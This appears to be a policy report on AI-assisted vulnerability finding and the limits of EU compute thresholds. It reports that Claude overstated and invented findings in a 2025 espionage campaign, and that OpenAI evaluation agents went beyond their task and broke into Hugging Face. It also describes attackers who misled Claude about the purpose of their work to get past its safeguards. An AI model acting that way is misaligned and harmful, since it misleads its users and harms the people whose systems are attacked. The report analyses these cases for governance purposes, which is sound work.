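With GPT-OSS-20B, the scanner removed the false alarms about this flaw but added one missed detection, without any change to the model. However, three attempts are very few, and the test did not count false alarms about other parts of the file.

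Fort then ran the scanner on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code with GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model OpenAI offered. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic checks. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 most promising ones by hand, with help from coding assistants, and several were real. A FreeBSD developer confirmed one of them, and the project's security team began investigating another that had apparently been there for 26 years. The model calls for all of Fort's experiments cost less than $100, not including the time people spent on the review.

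In *System Over Model, Tested*, the outside researcher clearbluejar repeated part of this work, running the scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw. Both models missed the flaw at first. On further attempts at that file, one model found it 17 times out of 17, and the other model's finding passed the checks in 11 of 14 tries. False alarms were a more lasting problem. The first model's run produced 30 findings, of which only one was a real defect, and it was not the known flaw.

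clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model had to check whether an attacker could actually reach each supposed flaw. This reduced the 30 findings to 5, and the other model's 21 to 4. In a separate test, the new stage kept the known FreeBSD flaw five times out of five. Since the models stayed the same, the improvement came from the scaffold and the extra computing it used. clearbluejar teaches a course on building such systems, but has published the code and results so that others can check them.

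More capable public models can find more flaws when they work as agents. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD discovery. Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one, which it had missed in all of Semgrep's whole-file attempts. Both models only partly reproduced two other discoveries. Vidoc sells security services too, and its agents' instructions differed from Semgrep's prompt, but the contrast suggests that whether a model finds a difficult flaw can depend on how it searches.

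A good scaffold therefore provides much of what a model needs to find vulnerabilities in a large program, but the model still limits which ones can be found. When Fort tested his scanner on 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE's full commercial system had found, the scanner reliably detected only a handful.

### The later record on OpenSSL and curl

OpenSSL encrypts a large share of internet traffic, and experts have examined its code for decades. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reports that AISLE found 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities OpenSSL disclosed in three releases between September 2025 and April 2026. OpenSSL has confirmed much of this. AISLE quotes Tomáš Mráz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer, as saying that AISLE disclosed all 12 security issues fixed in January. OpenSSL's own list, *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, names AISLE's researchers as finders, though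 they share at least one credit with someone from another company.

In the April OpenSSL release, AISLE received credit for five vulnerabilities and Anthropic for one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. These counts don't measure how hard each company searched, and Anthropic may have spent much less effort on OpenSSL than on the operating systems and browsers it wrote about.

The record of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, allows a closer comparison because several systems searched the same code in turn. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes the results. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se, earlier AI tools, including AISLE's, had already led to between 200 and 300 repairs when somebody with access to Mythos Preview scanned the code in May. Stenberg wrote that he saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than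 those tools, while accepting that they had had easier bugs to find. The main searches since then produced these results:

| Date in 2026 | Searcher | Findings reported | Vulnerabilities confirmed by curl |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos Preview | 5 claimed vulnerabilities, plus ordinary bugs | 1 |
| June | An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI models | 22 issues | 1 |
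| August | AISLE | 29 issues | 6 |
| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 claimed vulnerabilities, plus 23 ordinary bugs | 5 |

The June figure comes from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, and the November figures come from *curl on OSS-Scanner*, on daniel.haxx.se. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026* also credits AISLE with six of the 18 vulnerabilities fixed in that month's release, then a record for the project.

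The August search is the best evidence for AISLE's system. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort quotes Stenberg as writing on 24 August that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's security scanner also showed an empty list. Within days, AISLE had reported 29 issues in almost the same code. AISLE says the curl developers dismissed only one as a false alarm and treated 22 as ordinary bugs. It also reproduces a post in which Stenberg scored Mythos 0 and AISLE 29.

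A search that finds nothing more therefore does not show that the code is free of flaws. In November, Anthropic's scanner found five vulnerabilities after AISLE and many others had searched. By then the curl developers had also become stricter about what they counted as a vulnerability. A post on daniel.haxx.se in October had announced 22 more vulnerabilities without naming the finders, including one serious enough for the project to bring its release forward.

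AISLE's advantage in these searches probably came from its scaffold, because the company says it uses widely available models, and Mythos is probably stronger than any of them. But AISLE's record doesn't establish Fort's original claim about small open-weight models, because he writes that the company has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and it doesn't say which one found each flaw. It also hasn't published how much computing or expert labour went into each search. AISLE doesn't try to turn the flaws it finds into working attacks, the area where Mythos Preview's lead was clearest.

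### The espionage campaign of autumn 2025

Before Mythos existed, attackers had already begun to automate parts of their work other than finding flaws. Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group built a framework around Claude Code, connected it to mostly ordinary open-source security tools, and gave the model false information about the purpose of the work.

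The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could match.

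Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, for example, and presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A scaffold that tested each claim automatically could remove some of these errors, much as the extra stages in AISLE's and clearbluejar's scanners removed false alarms.

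The share of work done by AI does not measure how much danger the AI added. If the share refers to working time, people still did 10 to 20% of the work, so the same team could run at most five to ten times as many operations as before. The real increase was probably smaller, because checking the AI's claims also took time. The automation also may not have made any single operation more likely to succeed. The figures come only from Anthropic, which did not publish the technical evidence that outside investigators would need to check them.

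The campaign got its speed and scale from combining parts that anyone could obtain. The security tools could already carry out individual steps, but a person had to read each result and decide what to do next. Claude took over most of that work, and Anthropic believes that models a year older could not have done it as well. The campaign therefore depended on both a recent improvement in models and a scaffold that used it. The group supplied the targets, its experience and the staff to follow up, which are closer to asset gains.

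Agents can also combine their efforts without anyone planning it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation pooled their work and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### How far outsiders are behind

The attackers in the 2025 campaign depended on a closed model, so Anthropic could see what they were doing and block their accounts. Nobody can monitor or block someone in this way if they run an open-weight model on private computers, but the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones.

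AISI estimates that this gap is now four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It tested models on its simulated networks and on 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, with five attempts at each task. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step corporate network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked security skills or because it lost track of a long task.

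The estimate may be slightly too long, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. AISI also compared them only with closed models released before the jump in April 2026, and it warns that the estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump as quickly.

The lag between open-weight and closed models limits what outsiders can achieve, even with a very good scaffold. If a kind of attack requires the exploit-writing ability that first appeared in Mythos Preview, people who rely on open-weight models may have to wait until one of those models has it. Meanwhile, defenders can use the best closed models to help repair software.

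But the lag between models does not measure how far behind a complete system is. At AISI's earlier doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means that open-weight models can handle cyber tasks about a third to a half as long as the best closed models can. A larger token budget made a bigger difference than that in AISI's tests. An outsider who spends heavily on an open-weight model could therefore match what a newer closed model achieved in a test with a small budget. The outsider would still be behind the best systems, because the closed model would also improve with more tokens, but could have crossed a fixed threshold of danger.

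Low prices make this easier. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. The gap was much larger between Opus 4.5 ($12.50) and DeepSeek V4-Pro ($0.28). Safeguards barely interfered with the tests of the two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A shorter lag also gives outsiders a better model to use with the scaffolds they already have, some of which are free. AISLE has open-sourced its simple scanner, and clearbluejar has open-sourced the stage that removes false alarms. clearbluejar's experiments cost about $12 through a commercial service, and both models can run on a single consumer graphics card. Once people have downloaded a model and a scaffold like these, no company can withdraw them, and any later improvement to the scaffold will work with the model they already have.

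## What compute thresholds count and what they miss

Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, so laws on advanced AI place most duties on developers, and many of those duties apply before release. Lawmakers usually decide which developers should have the heaviest duties by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which extra duties apply.

The European Union's AI Act sets a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Since June 2026, US officials have relied more on their judgement of what a model can do than on its training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the European and American thresholds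 with Britain's non-statutory approach and finds that none of them deals with inference compute.

### The European threshold

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for AI systems, which combine a model with other components such as a user interface. A company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market is the model's provider. It must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some models carry "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Their providers must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

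*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online copy of the law as amended to July 2026, gives two ways for a model to enter this group. The model can have "high impact capabilities", which regulators presume if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, or the Commission can designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

For a standard language model, training compute is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Developers plan training on this scale well in advance, so they can usually tell before it starts whether a model will cross the threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that they will. They can also argue that their model is less capable than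 expected for its compute, but they must supply evidence.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Until then, people can build on these models even though their providers have not yet had to meet the new duties.

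### What goes into the total

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* reproduces the part of the Act's preamble that explains the total. It covers whatever computing a developer uses before release to make the model more capable, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how developers should apply this:

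| Use of compute | Part of the total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and the developer's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Training the teacher model used for distillation | No |
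| Testing the model for dangers | No |
| Running the finished model for users | No |

The count therefore clearly includes merging, which was hard to classify as a model gain or a systems gain. Suppose a developer makes two versions of one model. They share 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, and each has 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of separate training, for a total of 9.5 × 10²⁴ per version, just under the threshold. If the developer merges them and counts the shared part once, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold, although averaging the weights took almost no compute.

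Distillation adds much less to a model's compute total. The developer counts the compute a teacher model uses to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A teacher with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate a billion tokens, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold. A student model can therefore acquire an advanced skill with little change to its total.

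Compute thresholds count inference used to develop a model, but not inference by its users. A developer who runs a model for months to produce private training data must count all of that compute, while a user who runs the finished model just as much adds nothing to the total. Ord (2025) draws the same distinction in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, and expects training compute to keep growing and thresholds to keep some of their value if developers mostly use extra inference compute to train better models. If users mostly use it for their own tasks, he expects that the thresholds will no longer reflect what people can do.

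### Designating a model below the line

The drafters knew that training compute was an imperfect measure. The European Commission's early Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, acknowledges that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". The Act's designation process is meant to cover these models.

When deciding whether to designate a model, the European Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They include the model's size, training data and training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, and how many people and businesses use it. Another criterion covers test results, including the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". In an answer about AI agents, the Commission writes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

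The Act therefore already has a legal route for treating a small model with a powerful scaffold as a systemic risk. But someone must first notice what the combination can do, each model needs a separate designation decision, and the duties begin only when the provider learns of that decision. The duties fall on the model's provider, even if an unrelated company built the scaffold that made the model dangerous. If the weights are already public, the provider can do little about copies that other people hold.

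The legal standard also doesn't match the dangers well. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the guidelines state that this level isn't fixed. Developers' thresholds for biological weapons are closer to fixed because they describe how much help a person would get. As leading models improve, a system that could give that much help may no longer be near the most advanced. The Commission could still act on the grounds of a model's impact, but the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP would not apply.

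### When someone else changes the model

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses compute as an indicator, treating the company as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models.

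A company that modifies a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of that compute, or 10²⁵ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, here under 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a modification would have to be more than 33 times as large to meet the criterion. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently do and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* adds that the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

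The duties of a company that crosses the line depend on the original model. For most models, the company only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original had systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties.

The threshold is proportional to the original model's compute because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. This makes sense as a measure of the amount of training, but a model's danger doesn't necessarily depend on that amount. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can undo an open-weight model's safeguards with inexpensive fine-tuning. Such a change could greatly alter the model's risk while using far less than a third of its original training compute. The guidelines' general test, a significant change in systemic risk, would cover this case, but the numerical indicator would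 not.

### Four firms that add capability

Four invented firms show how these rules apply to the combinations in earlier chapters. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, so the entries are interpretations of the texts, not established law.

| What the firm does | Change in the model's training compute | The firm's duties | The original developer's duties |
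|---|---|---|---|
| Builds only a scaffold | None | Rules for AI systems, where they apply | Full safety duties if the model has systemic risk, otherwise mainly documentation |
| Fine-tunes a model | Usually under 1% | As for the scaffold, unless the change takes more than a third of the original compute | Unchanged |
| Orchestrates several models | None | Rules for AI systems, where they apply | Each developer is responsible for its own model |
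| Runs a below-threshold model with a very large inference budget | None | Rules for AI systems, where they apply | Mainly documentation, unless the Commission designates the model |

The rules for AI systems depend largely on their use. The strictest cover sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and others require chatbots to disclose that they are machines. When the Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. A tool for finding software flaws could easily fall outside the strictest rules, however capable it is.

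Under the guidelines, the scaffold builder becomes a model's provider in one unusual case, when it sells a system containing the model in the EU even though the model's developer has clearly excluded that market. For fine-tuning through a developer's online service, the guidelines suggest looking at who controls the weights to decide who made the change.

The guidelines add up training compute when a developer merges or reuses weights in a new model, but not when a system passes messages between separate models. Three models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each therefore remain below the threshold, even if the system that combines them outperforms a single model above it.

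In all four cases, much depends on the original developer. The provider of a model with systemic risk must consider risks from both its development and its use, throughout the model's life. According to the Commission's answer on AI agents, this includes considering the model's autonomous abilities and its use in agents. A developer can reasonably be expected to foresee that customers will give a model a search engine or let it run commands.

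The guidelines transfer responsibility for very large modifications because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how they will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes, or at least should try to. A scaffold that somebody invents a year later, or a partner model that does not exist yet, would be harder to foresee. The experiments on scaffolds give reason to doubt that compute is a good guide to which effects a provider can foresee. For example, OpenCode's unexpected 14-point lead over another scaffold with one model required no training.

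### The argument that thresholds fail

Ord argues against compute thresholds because they can miss dangerous systems. A threshold selects models by their training compute, but the danger depends on what a whole system can do, and people can greatly increase that without more training. Some systems built on models below the threshold will therefore be as capable as models above it. A regulator who relies on the threshold will miss those systems unless another rule covers them.

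Ord suggests a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth an increase of 0.7 orders of magnitude in pre-training compute. In his example, a user takes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and multiplies its inference compute by 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. Since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The studies he cites put the value between 0.5 and 1, which gives a range from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

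Ruiloba Portilla later estimated that a tenfold cut in training compute requires about 25 times more inference compute, which implies a value of 0.72. This is surprisingly close to Ord's value, given that the two estimates use different data, but both are averages that may hide large differences between tasks. At Ord's value, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 27 times more inference compute to match one at the European threshold. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets on cyber tasks, so an increase of this size is realistic for at least some dangerous work.

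Extra inference compute will not help every model or task. Ord's main caveat is that many methods reach a plateau, after which more inference compute does nothing. An old model given 100,000 times its usual budget might waste most of it. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, for example, extra tokens barely helped on medical questions. The argument is therefore much stronger for tasks on which an agent can test its own work, such as breaking into a computer, than for those that need a laboratory.

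Ord also notes that heavy inference limits how many people can use a capability. If each task takes 100 times more compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. A below-threshold model with a huge inference budget is therefore unlikely to match a stronger model across millions of users. But Ord expects people to use such budgets on a few important tasks first, and one successful attack on an important target could do great harm.

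Scaffolds support the argument less strongly than inference does. Davidson and colleagues found many gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, which would make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained near or above the threshold. But many of those gains were measured against a model that had little other help. Liu and Han found almost no average difference between mature coding scaffolds, so replacing one good scaffold with another will probably not raise a model's performance to that level.

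According to Ansari, Hooker argued in a 2024 critique that the link between training compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. If that is right, training compute would be a poor way to rank models by risk, which is a larger problem than a few systems falling below a threshold. Ansari concludes that the idea that training compute determines capability is now "empirically false at the frontier".

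Training still explains a great deal of what a model can do, even though other factors matter too. Mythos Preview wrote working exploits in the same simple scaffold in which Opus 4.6 nearly always failed. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, while the two newer OpenAI models solved it in every completed attempt. Neither comparison separates the effect of training compute from that of better data and methods, but both show large differences between the underlying models that people had not closed with scaffolds or inference.

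In the EU, rules other than the compute threshold may cover these systems. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, and the original developer may have a duty to consider how people use it. But these safeguards depend on someone foreseeing the danger or discovering it in time, whereas the threshold applies automatically.

### The case for a cheap first filter

Ord, citing Heim and Koessler's 2024 work, says the main advantage of a compute threshold is that it picks out the few models that could be dangerous and leaves the great majority alone, so a regulator can look closely at those few. On this view, a threshold can be defended even if training compute doesn't measure danger accurately, because crossing it is a reason to test a model, and the tests should show how dangerous the model is.

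Compute thresholds have practical advantages. The guidelines point out that compute combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that developers can estimate quite easily. They ask for an estimate accurate to within 30%. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, adds that large training runs need big, expensive computing centres, which are hard to hide and which few companies can afford. Regulators can also use compute to identify a model before it is finished, when its capabilities can't yet be tested.

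Suppose developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year, and 40 are above the compute threshold. With good scaffolds and large budgets, 12 of the 1,000 would be dangerous, including ten of the 40. A regulator who thoroughly tests only the 40 finds ten of the 12 dangerous models for 4% of the cost of testing all 1,000, or one for every four tests. Finding the other two would take another 960 tests, or 480 each.

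The calculation works only if most dangerous combinations contain a model above the threshold. The evidence suggests that the most capable ones do. The three models in Land's puzzle-solving system were among the best of their time, and the tools in *AgentIdeaBench* helped strong models but slightly hurt weak ones. The systems that went furthest in AISI's attacks on simulated networks also used leading models. Developers rarely publish their training compute, but the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so most of these models are very likely above 10²⁵.

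A pair of models can also be dangerous because one of them is above the compute threshold. For example, when a capable model that refuses harmful requests is combined with a weaker one that complies, most of the ability comes from the capable model. A threshold would bring the capable model to a regulator's attention, though it would miss the weaker one. The regulator would still have to test the capable model with its safeguards switched off.

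Even writers who support compute thresholds do not regard them as sufficient. Ansari reports that Pistillo and colleagues want capability tests and post-release monitoring alongside thresholds. Ansari also summarises a detailed defence of the European threshold by Erben and colleagues, who limit their framework to training and treat inference as an open problem.

### Smaller and open-weight models

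This defence of compute thresholds is weaker when people with harmful aims can't use the strongest combinations of models and tools. An attacker whom the developers of closed models would block may choose an open-weight model that nobody can monitor. In that case, whether the best system the attacker can use contains a model above the compute threshold matters more than whether the best system in the world does.

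Some useful combinations clearly fall below the threshold. Qwen3-4B, the small model that matched larger ones by using more inference compute, has about 4 billion parameters. Even with 36 trillion training tokens, the most in any of the Commission's examples, the formula above gives about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a twelfth of the threshold.

GPT-OSS-20B is also far below the threshold. It uses only about 3.6 billion parameters at a time, so training it on the same data would take about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Later stages of training could add to both figures, but they would have to use far more compute than pre-training to bring either model to the threshold. Yet with AISLE's scanner, GPT-OSS-20B found the known FreeBSD flaw in most attempts, which is a real security skill and evidence that models below the threshold aren't necessarily harmless. That skill falls well short of the exploit-writing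 that made Mythos Preview worrying, so the worst dangers may still lie above the threshold.

The Act exempts developers who release such models under a free and open-source licence from most of the documentation duties, provided they publish enough information about the model and do not charge for it. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, but neither would reveal what the model could do in a good scaffold. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Developers of open-weight models above the compute threshold therefore have the same safety duties as developers of closed ones, though the Commission acknowledges that these duties may be harder to carry out once the weights are public.

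Ord argues that open-weight models are less attractive to people with harmful aims if they reach dangerous levels only with vast amounts of inference compute, because the user has to pay for it. AISI's prices suggest that this cost is already low, since a long attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost little more than a dollar. Cost may remain a serious obstacle for someone who needs thousands of attempts rather than a few.

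Better training methods also let developers train more capable models each year without crossing a fixed compute threshold. Kembery cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 13. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a tenth in about 28 months, roughly as long as the Act has been in force. A developer could therefore now use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ when the Act took effect. Scaffolds and larger inference budgets would add further capability.

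Most political pressure has been to raise the threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold. The news service MLex had reported in August 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, which Mayer Brown (2026) describes as a simplification of the Act, left the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

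If the threshold covers dozens of ordinary models, it no longer picks out the few that need close attention, which is a good argument for raising it. But a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would exclude a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which needs smaller gains from tools and inference to reach a dangerous capability than a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. The higher the threshold, the more the law has to rely on designation to cover such a model. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk.

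### Never covered, weakly tested, or nobody's duty

Compute thresholds can miss a dangerous combination for more than one reason. One is that the model used too little training compute to be covered. GPT-OSS-20B in a vulnerability scanner is an example of this kind of system. Lowering the threshold would help in principle, but regulators would have to lower it more than tenfold to cover a model trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. They would then have many more harmless models to examine.

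A model may also be covered but tested too weakly. The Commission's *General FAQ* requires providers to use "standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools", but that wording does not specify how many tokens to allow per attempt or which scaffolds to try. A developer could comply with a duty to test by using a small token budget, yet miss that the model would cross a danger threshold with a larger budget. Lowering the compute threshold would not help, because the model is already above it.

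This failure may be more serious than the first for the most capable systems. It affects the models that provide the largest jumps in capability, and it can happen even when the law works as intended and the developer is honest. It is also the easiest to observe, because an independent tester can repeat the evaluation with a larger budget or a better scaffold and see whether the result changes.

The person who adds the capability may have no duty to check for danger. Someone who builds a scaffold around a model may understand the resulting system far better than the model's developer, who may not know that the system exists. If the builder adds private data or specialised equipment, the developer may be unable to test the same combination even after hearing about it. The developer remains responsible for foreseeable risks from a model above the compute threshold, but if the model is below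 it, it may be that no one has a duty to assess the combination.

More duties for scaffold builders would help only with those who follow the rules. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign built its own framework around Claude Code for an operation that was already illegal, and would not have tested the framework for a regulator. Duties could work better for companies that sell scaffolds openly or publish them for others to use. Hobbyists who share code for free are harder to cover, because the Act's rules for model providers concern models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity".

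## Rules that look beyond training compute

Lawmakers could place duties closer to the point where people add capability, or require developers to allow for such additions in their own tests. The main proposals cover different gains and give the work to different people:

| Proposal | Gains it would mainly catch | Who carries the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Tests based on an attacker's resources | Foreseeable inference and systems gains | The model's developer |
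| Safety margins | Gains that arrive after the tests | The model's developer |
| Retesting after release | New scaffolds that become public | The model's developer |
| System governance | Systems gains | The company that builds the system |
| Entity governance | Any gain within one company | The company as a whole |
| Agent governance | Gains from agents working together | Those who build and run agents |
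| Cloud governance | Inference gains | Cloud providers |
| Societal resilience | Any gain, including asset gains | Those who protect likely targets |

### Tests based on an attacker's resources

A developer cannot find the absolute limit of what a model can do, because there is always another scaffold or a larger token budget to try. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. One such actor might be a skilled programmer with $10,000 and a month to spend.

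The actor's budget affects how the developer should test. An attempt at one of AISI's cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so the programmer could afford about 1,000 attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds 0.5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is over 99%. An evaluator who makes ten attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing a success, and would probably conclude that the model cannot do the task. The evaluator must make enough attempts to notice a rare success or see how close the failed attempts came to succeeding, but doesn't have to spend as much as the attacker.

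Capability gains from assets such as classified data or specialised equipment are harder to test for, because the developer lacks those assets. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities, who could use such assets to test a model. The results might apply only to the particular assets used.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, object more generally that tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one common kind of software flaw in a published benchmark. With the scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several.

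Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could, in principle, rule out misuse of an existing model if the testers were better than any attacker at drawing out its abilities. Developers have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but they lose these if they release the weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outperform amateurs but perhaps not states. A standard based on an attacker's resources therefore makes sense, because it lets a developer claim that a model is safe from misuse by a programmer with $10,000 without claiming that it is safe from misuse by an intelligence agency.

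### Safety margins

Safety margins, like the buffer that Davidson and colleagues recommended, leave room below a danger threshold for improvements that testers did not foresee. Anthropic once put a number on this margin in its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how the approach has developed:

| Version | Effort to bring out abilities | Margin | Next assessment |
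|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1% of compute | Sixfold | After three months |
| October 2024 | Comparable to what adversaries would make | Informal estimates of later improvement | After six months of accumulated enhancements, or sooner if effective compute grows fourfold |
| July 2026 | "Significant effort", with no set budget or scaffold | No set figure | A report every three to six months |

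Effective compute combines the amount of computing with improvements in training methods. A sixfold margin in effective compute would cover the roughly twofold gain that METR's 2024 experiment implies, but few of the 5- to 20-fold gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the margin should be.

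Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public log, where it admitted not fully following the first version. Some of its tests left out basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting and choosing the best of several answers. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged it unlikely that it had missed much capability, but both techniques were already public, so outsiders could have used them immediately.

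Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in mid-2025, Anthropic asked whether a model would stay below the policy's thresholds "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". That wording excludes unexpected scaffolds, which are the main reason to keep a safety margin below the thresholds.

An alternative to a numerical margin is to watch for the skills that a dangerous ability requires. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes a graded series of these skills, each a step closer to an unacceptable risk. Developers would tell government institutes as soon as they found one of the skills in a model, before releasing it. This would suit tasks where an agent is weak at only one stage, because testing each stage separately would show how close the agent is to completing the task, even if it almost never does.

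Barnett and Thiergart doubt that the warning signs will always appear before the dangerous ability. A single better method of drawing out a model's abilities could reveal the early skills and the dangerous ability at the same time. Graded warnings are therefore more useful for gradual progress than for the jumps that a new scaffold can produce.

### What the current frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rules on scaffolds. Testers use the strongest settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later achieve, and says it will reassess its tests as techniques improve.

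The framework also applies to agents that substantially advance the leading edge of capability, even if OpenAI uses them only internally, and to major changes in how people can use an existing model. Some of its thresholds describe a model together with its tools. The highest cyber threshold, Critical, refers to a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet this threshold, "with the right tools and access".

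These rules may change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

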